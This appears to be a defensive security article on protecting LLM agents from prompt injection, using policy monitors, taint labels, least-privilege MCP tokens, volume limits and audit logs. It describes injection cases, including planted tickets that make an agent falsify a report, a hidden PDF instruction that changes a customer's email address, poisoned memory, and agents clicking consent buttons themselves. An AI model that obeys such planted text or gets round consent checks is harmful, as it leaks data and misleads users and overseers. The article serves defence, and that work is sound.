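|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Careful argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task permissions and a flow rule | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The strongest monitor refused nearly all of the attacker's calls that the models proposed. The models were no more cautious with it in place, and still proposed these calls in 64% and 84% of runs. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector stopped every attack on the larger model, but 10% still succeeded against the smaller one. All these attacks were fixed in advance.

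The strongest monitor let through 2 attacks with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one. All 14 came from a single task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The 156 attacks were spread evenly over 13 tasks, so each task had 12, and the larger model therefore wrote the false report every time. Its 7.7% average comes entirely from this task, on which the monitor gave it no protection.

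The near-perfect result on the other 12 tasks is partly due to the experiment's design, because the monitor's permissions matched the list of authorised actions that the researchers used for scoring. The experiment shows what a complete and correct policy can do, but not how often operators will succeed in writing one.

The larger model completed 99% of harmless tasks both with and without the monitor. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% with the monitor, because without it the model made unauthorised calls of its own in 40% of harmless runs. Task permissions stopped these mistakes as well as the attacks.

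For the simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues replaced the language model with a program. In the harshest setting, the program always tried to carry out the attack, as a fully compromised model would. They rated each action's severity from 0 to 10 and counted 8 or above as severe. Writing a file scored 3, and changing a system's configuration scored 9. Without a defence, every episode ended in a severe action. With the strongest monitor, none did, but 23% of episodes (equivalent to 3 of the 13 tasks) still ended in a less severe violation.

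The severity ratings are assumptions, but this result does not depend on how well any model resists injection. A monitor limits what the model can do even if it obeys every injected instruction, while training and detectors lower the chance that it obeys. The monitor's protection depends on the quality of its policy and of the software that enforces it.

### Harmful content in permitted calls

These checks do not prevent attacks like the false pressure report. Mehta's agent has permission to email Okafor a summary, and a planted ticket could make the summary leave out a serious complaint or include a link to a malicious site. The tool, the recipient and the confidentiality labels would all still be correct. A rule against untrusted text in the email would stop this, but it would also block every accurate summary, because those have to come from the tickets too.

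*Progent*'s checks have nothing to check if the attacker only wants to change the agent's answer to the user, a limitation that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also lists. This limitation applies to the supplier in Wang and colleagues' study, whose text influenced what the agent recommended.

The harm false content can do depends on who relies on it. Aljumaily and colleagues rate the severity of a false report at 3 out of 10 because they score the tool, not what the agent writes with it. If an engineer uses the report to decide whether a pipe is safe, it could do more damage than many of the actions they call severe.

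### The cost of writing policies

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and an attacker would look for any that are missing. Another part of the simulation removed some of the strongest monitor's rules. The average harm from a fully compromised model was 0.69 out of 10 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 when that chance was 60%.

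Taint tracking needs labels as well as rules. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but an operator can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If the operator wrongly marks a customer's comment field as trusted, the monitor will treat an instruction planted there as safe. Marking everything as untrusted would avoid this error but leave the agent able to do very little.

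A language model can write some of the rules, as in Progent, but its mistakes then become part of the policy. Another option is to give the agent narrower jobs. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, in a paper that Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. An agent that only sorts tickets into categories needs a much simpler policy than one that does whatever Mehta asks.

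### The Rule of Two and human approval

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler design rule that an operator can apply before writing any detailed policy. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers an agent that can make changes without sending data out. Mehta's agent has all three properties, since it reads customers' tickets, has access to their records and can send email. The operator could remove one by cutting off the agent's access to customer records, limiting its email to trusted recipients, or showing it only text by trusted authors, much as GitHub's optional mode does. An agent can also change which of these properties it has during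 a session. For example, it might search the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

If a task needs all three, Meta recommends that a person approve the agent's actions or that the operator find another reliable way to check them. Meta warns that people may approve actions without looking at them, and in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, human approval alone put no limit on the harm a compromised model could do.

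Human review was more useful in the simulation when it covered what the monitor could not judge. Having a reviewer check permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted content reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26, with about 0.57 approval requests per harmless task. The simulated reviewer usually recognised a bad request, but a real reviewer may find this harder when checking a summary. For example, Mehta would have to read the tickets herself to notice that the agent had left out a serious complaint.

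## What can a service do if it assumes the agent is hostile?

A monitor in the harness protects an internal service only if the agent's operator installed it and configured it correctly. The team that runs the ticket system usually cannot check either. Their service must handle each request using only the request itself and the credential that comes with it. But the team can design the service as if every agent already obeyed an attacker, which limits the damage when one does.

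Web developers have long assumed that a browser may be hostile. They don't rely on it to enforce rules, because whoever controls it can change what it sends. An online shop that displays a truck at $40,000, for example, accepts only the item's number from the browser and looks up the price in its own database. *Rogue Agents*, a post by Twilio, which sells messaging services to developers, applies the same rule to agents. Its example of a failure is a sales agent that lets a customer buy a truck for $1.

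The rule applies even to an agent that the organisation built itself and runs on its own servers. No outsider can edit the harness, but the model writes the tool calls, and anyone whose text it reads can influence them. The arguments of a call therefore deserve no more trust than a web form that a stranger filled in. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post on the same idea, compares the service to a prison that lets a defence lawyer visit an inmate. The prison cooperates with the lawyer without assuming that the lawyer is on its side.

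A service can also leave the model fewer things to decide. In Twilio's product, software outside the model attaches the user's identity to each request. A service that sends text messages can use it to look up the user's phone number in its own records instead of taking a number from the model, so planted text cannot redirect the message. A refund tool could similarly accept only an order number and work out the amount and the customer's card itself. The model would still choose the order, so it could refund the wrong one.

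### Acting with the user's rights

*AI Agents Security* recommends giving an agent the same access as the user it represents. A shopping agent could read that customer's invoices and search the catalogue, but it could not open another customer's orders, however the request was worded. It could make changes only through the shop's ordinary API, with the usual checks. If a 17-year-old's agent tried to buy alcohol, the function that adds items to the basket would reject the request.

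This is harder to arrange when one service calls another. Suppose the ticket system's MCP server has to look up orders in the payment service. It could simply forward the token it received from the agent, which developers call token passthrough. MCP forbids this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) sets these rules:

- When a client requests a token, it must name the server that it wants to use the token with. This server is the token's audience.
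- The server must check the audience and refuse a token meant for any other server.
- If the server calls a further service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server. It must not pass on the one it received.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the risks of accepting tokens issued for another service. If the payment service accepted tokens meant for the ticket system, an agent could call the payment service directly and avoid the ticket system's rate limits and checks. The payment service's logs might also attribute requests to the wrong client, which would make an incident harder to investigate.

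These rules make it harder for an attack to spread to other services, but a compromised agent can still misuse the ticket system, because its token is meant for that system. The rules cover only servers that clients reach over the web and that use MCP's authorisation. A server that communicates with the agent through a local connection should instead take its credentials from its environment. Even where the rules apply, developers often skip the audience check, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login and identity software.

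The separate token can also grant too much authority. Corgea's *MCP Security Best Practices* warns that if an MCP server uses its own broad privileges instead of the requesting user's, a user with few rights or a manipulated model can reach data that should be off limits. If the ticket system's server called the payment service as an administrator, it would comply with the passthrough rule but would itself be a confused deputy.

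### One ticket system, three designs

Suppose the ticket system holds 60,000 tickets, of which Mehta's team can open 3,000. She can reply to customers and issue one refund of up to £300 per ticket. She asks the agent to summarise her 25 open tickets, and one of them contains planted instructions. What a compromised agent could reach depends on its token:

| Token | Tickets it could read | Changes it could make |
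|---|---|---|
| Shared administrator account | 60,000 | Edit or delete any ticket, issue any refund, create new accounts |
| Mehta's rights | 3,000 | Reply to her team's customers, issue refunds of up to £300 |
| Limited to this task | 25 | None |

If the agent uses the administrator account, the worst outcome may be that it creates an account for the attacker, which would keep working after the organisation revokes the agent's token.

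Limiting the agent to Mehta's rights protects the other 57,000 tickets. But the agent could still copy one customer's details into a reply on the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. It could also issue up to £900,000 in refunds if nothing limited their number. Fidelis Security gives a similar example of a support bot that should only look up past orders but can also issue refunds, because its token allows more than the task needs.

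The task-limited token lets the agent read the 25 tickets for, say, ten minutes. The agent could still write a misleading summary. If it also held a token for Mehta's email, it could send the contents of the tickets to a stranger, and the ticket system could not stop it. Each service can limit only the damage done through that service, so a narrow token for one does not make up for a broad token for another.

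An ordinary read scope would cover all 3,000 tickets. To limit the token to 25, the authorisation server has to record which tickets the task covers, and the ticket system has to check each request against that record. Relying on a token's scopes without such checks is a common mistake, according to *Security Best Practices*. The limits also have to be in place before the model reads a ticket, because a compromised agent could otherwise request a broader token.

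The ten-minute lifetime protects less than the other limits here, because an injected call may follow within seconds of the agent reading the ticket, while the token is still valid. MCP recommends short-lived tokens mainly to reduce the harm from leaked ones, such as the npm token in the Cline case. In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

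### An identity for the agent

If the agent simply logs in as Mehta, the ticket system cannot distinguish its requests from hers. A separate identity for the agent allows the service to apply stricter limits to it. Let $P_{\text{user}}$ be what Mehta may do, $P_{\text{agent}}$ what the agent may do for anyone, and $P_{\text{task}}$ what the present task needs. The service should allow only what is in all three sets:

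$$P = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{task}}$$

For example, Mehta is allowed to refund up to £300, but the organisation might limit the agent to £50, even when it acts for her. When the agent's task is to write a summary, it isn't allowed to refund anything. The same rule would block the earlier request for everyone's salaries, because the employee isn't allowed to see them, even though the agent is.

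For this to work, the token has to identify both parties. According to Attribit, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, puts this information in a token field called `act`. MCP clients also send their name and version with each request. Because they supply these details themselves, the details are useful in a log but do not prove who the clients are.

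The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December 2025, gives similar advice. OWASP is a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, and it says more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to this one (OWASP, 2025). The list has separate entries for an attacker redirecting an agent's goals (ASI01) and for the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges (ASI03). For ASI03, Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises the recommended measures as short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, a policy check on every action, and a separate identity for each agent. The OWASP list reflects expert judgement and does not quantify how much each measure reduces harm.

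The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a framework for agent identity in April 2026. In SC Media, CoSAI member Nik Kale says the framework covers signed descriptions of agents, continuing checks on their authority, and tokens that preserve the chain of delegation from the user. CoSAI's earlier paper on MCP sorts almost 40 threats into 12 categories.

NIST's work on agents is less settled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper for a possible project, and NIST (2026) invited comments on it until 2 April. Its questions covered identifying, authorising and auditing agents, and limiting prompt injection. Executive Gov reports that the project would exclude systems that only retrieve documents for a model. EchoLeak, however, leaked data from a product that worked roughly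 that way. NIST has since begun a series of posts on agent identity, and the second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

### Limits on volume

A service can also limit how much an agent does, even when each request is permissible. If an agent may issue at most $k$ refunds a day of at most $m$ pounds each, and it takes $d$ days for someone to notice a problem, the loss $L$ cannot exceed

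$$L \leq d \times k \times m$$

An agent limited to ten refunds a day of at most £50 each can refund no more than £1,500 in three days, compared with £900,000 under Mehta's rights alone. The operator can calculate this limit without knowing the attack success rate.

The service has to count refunds per user, not per session, or a new session would reset the count. It also needs a limit across all users, because if the same planted text reached the agents of 40 employees, the loss could be £60,000. Limits on reading are useful too, because an agent that opens 3,000 tickets to summarise 25 is doing something wrong, whatever the cause.

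The July 2026 version of MCP makes some of these limits easier to enforce. According to Model Context Protocol, each web request must now name the tool in a header, so a gateway (a program that passes requests between clients and servers) can count refund calls without reading the message body. The refund amount is still in the body, so the service has to check it.

A volume limit does not stop a single refund of £50. An attacker could also use up the limit to delay refunds that customers are owed.

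### Confirmation outside the agent's control

For more serious actions, the service can ask the user. The same version of MCP lets a server respond that it needs more input. The client then gets the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, says it plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or confirm a query that would delete data.

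The answer still reaches the server through the client. A well-designed host shows Mehta the question and records her click without involving the model. A badly designed host might let the model answer, and the server would receive the same message either way. Hossen's consent screens failed because the agent could press the button itself.

For large refunds, it would be safer to send a notification to Mehta's phone, provided the agent cannot operate the phone. Sending a link to her inbox would not be safe if the agent can read her email. The notification should give the order, amount and recipient from the service's own records, not the agent's explanation. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions.

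Pindrop argues in a comment to NIST that every later action an agent takes depends on the integrity of the human authorisation. Pindrop sells technology for verifying people, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but Hossen's results support the claim.

Kale proposes splitting important actions into a draft and a commit. In his example, a user asks for a summary of a PDF, and instructions hidden in it make the agent change a customer's email address and request a password reset. Under his proposal, the agent could only draft the new address. A separate tool would have to confirm the change after checking the session's state and, if necessary, asking a person. How much this helps depends on what the separate tool checks. If it checks only that the draft is recent, a compromised agent can create a draft and commit it immediately.

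He also suggests giving the service some evidence of what the user asked for. Software outside the model would combine a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the user's request with the operation it calls for, and sign the result. The service would refuse any call that did not match the signed operation. This would stop the agent from issuing a refund when the user asked for a summary, but not from issuing a wrong refund in the earlier broken-lamp task, because nobody can sign the order numbers before the agent has read the tickets.

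Services can also make harmful changes easier to reverse. The ticket system could keep deleted tickets for 30 days and prevent the agent from permanently deleting them sooner, and the payment service could hold agents' refunds for an hour before sending the money. These delays give people time to notice a problem, though they cannot undo a data leak.

### Labels on text from outsiders

The ticket system records who wrote each comment, which is information the harness often lacks. It can return this in a separate field, marking a customer's comment as external and a colleague's note as internal. The model may ignore the field, but a monitor that tracks taint can use it, and the operator no longer has to guess which text outsiders could have written. The label can still be wrong if a colleague pastes a customer's message into an internal note, because the ticket system will record the colleague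 as the author.

A gateway can enforce simpler labels for many services at once. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway that gives each tool a high or low label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for the places it writes to. SAMOS also tracks what the agent has read during the session.

Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs had demonstrated. When the agent read the public issue, the gateway marked the session as low. When the agent then tried to open a private repository, the gateway blocked the request without needing to detect the planted instructions. But the same rule would block a developer who wanted help with a public bug that involved private code.

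GitHub's tool for reading files works on both public and private repositories, so a single label does not fit it. Either the tool has to report each repository's confidentiality, or developers have to split it in two. Someone also has to label every tool by hand. The evaluation is a single case study, so it does not show how many other attacks SAMOS would stop or how much legitimate work it would block.

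### Tracing an action to the text behind it

When a refund looks suspicious, an investigator has to find out what prompted it. The earlier log line recorded the agent, the user and the order, but did not connect them to a task. A more useful line would be:

`09:14:22 user=r.mehta agent=support-agent task=7f3c call=4 action=issue_refund order=58213 amount=240.00 approved_by=none result=ok`

The task number links this line to the agent's own records. For task 7f3c, those records should contain Mehta's original request, every tool call with its arguments, and the full result of each call, including the author and version of each ticket. The investigator can then see that Mehta asked only for a summary and that the agent read 25 tickets before the fourth call.

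The instructions could have been in any of those tickets or in the agent's saved notes. If none stands out, the investigator can rerun the agent on test systems, leaving out one ticket at a time, to see which omission stops the refund. Each version needs several runs because the model samples its actions.

The harness has to supply the task number, because a compromised agent could otherwise attach its calls to somebody else's task. The July 2026 version of MCP no longer has sessions to group an agent's calls automatically. A server that needs to connect several calls can issue a reference, called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. *Security Best Practices* requires servers not to accept a handle as proof of identity, and recommends linking each handle to its user. Linking them stops one user from taking over another's work, but a handle is still poor evidence of which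 task a call came from, because it passes through the model.

The service should also record each time an agent asks for more permissions, including which ones it requested and which it received. A request for refund rights during a summarising task is a useful warning even if the service refuses it. According to MCP's guidance, a single broad scope hides this information, because an agent that already has every permission never needs to ask.

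### Why revoking the token is not enough

An organisation that discovers a compromised agent can revoke its token. This stops further requests with that token but leaves the planted ticket in the queue. If the organisation issues a new token and restarts the agent, the agent may read the ticket and follow its instructions again.

The instructions may also have spread to the agent's memory, the notes it saves for later sessions. OWASP's list has a separate entry for poisoned memory (ASI06). Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an attack on Google Gemini's memory as an example, and note that such attacks changed behaviour long after the first interaction. An agent with poisoned memory can already be compromised when a task starts, before it has read any tickets.

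A sensible order for the response would be:

1. Stop the agent and save copies of its context, memory and logs.
2. Revoke its tokens and test that they no longer work.
3. Remove the planted ticket from the agent's reach, and search for copies in summaries, wikis and other tickets.
4. Restore the memory to a version from before the agent first read the text, or delete it.
5. Reverse the agent's changes, including any accounts, tokens or forwarding rules it created.
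6. Issue a new token with narrower permissions and restart the agent.

The design of a token affects how quickly an organisation can revoke it. According to MCP's guidance, revoking a token with every permission disrupts everything that depends on it. Staff may hesitate to switch off an administrator account that 20 automated jobs share, but revoking a token issued for one summary interrupts only that summary.

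### When the user's own rights are enough

*AI Agents Security* argues that an agent with the user's rights can do only the damage that the user could do alone. A reader replied that this still includes damage the user would not do. In response, the author distinguished risks to the user from risks to the system. A swindler who persuades a grandmother to send gift cards creates a problem for her but not for her bank, while one who can persuade the bank's teller creates a problem for the bank too.

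The reader accepted the distinction but pointed out that some users are insiders, such as bank staff, an HR department or a developer with temporary access to live systems. This seems the more important point for internal tools, because their users are mostly employees. Mehta is in the same position as a bank teller. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the agent had only the reviewer's rights, which were enough to expose a confidential page.

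Giving the agent the employee's rights is still better than using a shared administrator account, and it stops employees from using the agent to exceed their own access. But within those rights, the agent should have only the permissions its task requires. This matters most for senior staff. An executive who wants help with a calendar may also be able to approve payments, but the agent does not need that permission to move a meeting.

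Another reader raised the problem of long sessions. A shopper might ask for drills with no complaints about overheating, so the agent reads reviews by strangers. A planted review can do little harm if the agent can only list drills, but it could also affect the shopper's account if the same session later has access to it. The author suggested giving such jobs to separate agents. Starting a new session with a new token for each task would serve the same purpose, as long as the agent's memory did not carry the old text into the new session.

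### The cost of narrow permissions

Narrow tokens make agents less convenient. If every new step needs another permission, the user has to keep approving requests and may stop reading them. MCP's guidance allows a server to ask only for the permissions the current operation needs, but recommends including related ones that are commonly used together, so that the user sees fewer requests. If a server gives no guidance on scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists. Both choices reduce interruptions, but they also give a compromised agent more permissions to misuse.

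Some people also refuse broad requests when the consent screen lists too many permissions. For routine jobs, an organisation can avoid most consent prompts by defining the permissions once. For example, a button labelled "Summarise my open tickets" can always produce the same read-only token without asking the user anything.

A fixed token does not suit an open-ended request such as "Sort out my open tickets". The ticket system could instead let the agent read all 25 tickets and draft replies and refunds, then show Mehta the drafts together on a page that the agent cannot alter. She might have to check 12 drafts at the end instead of answering 12 requests while the agent works. That would still take time, and she would have to open some tickets to judge whether a refund was justified. An organisation that wanted the agent to work overnight without her would have to let it commit some changes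 by itself and accept the losses that the volume limits allow.
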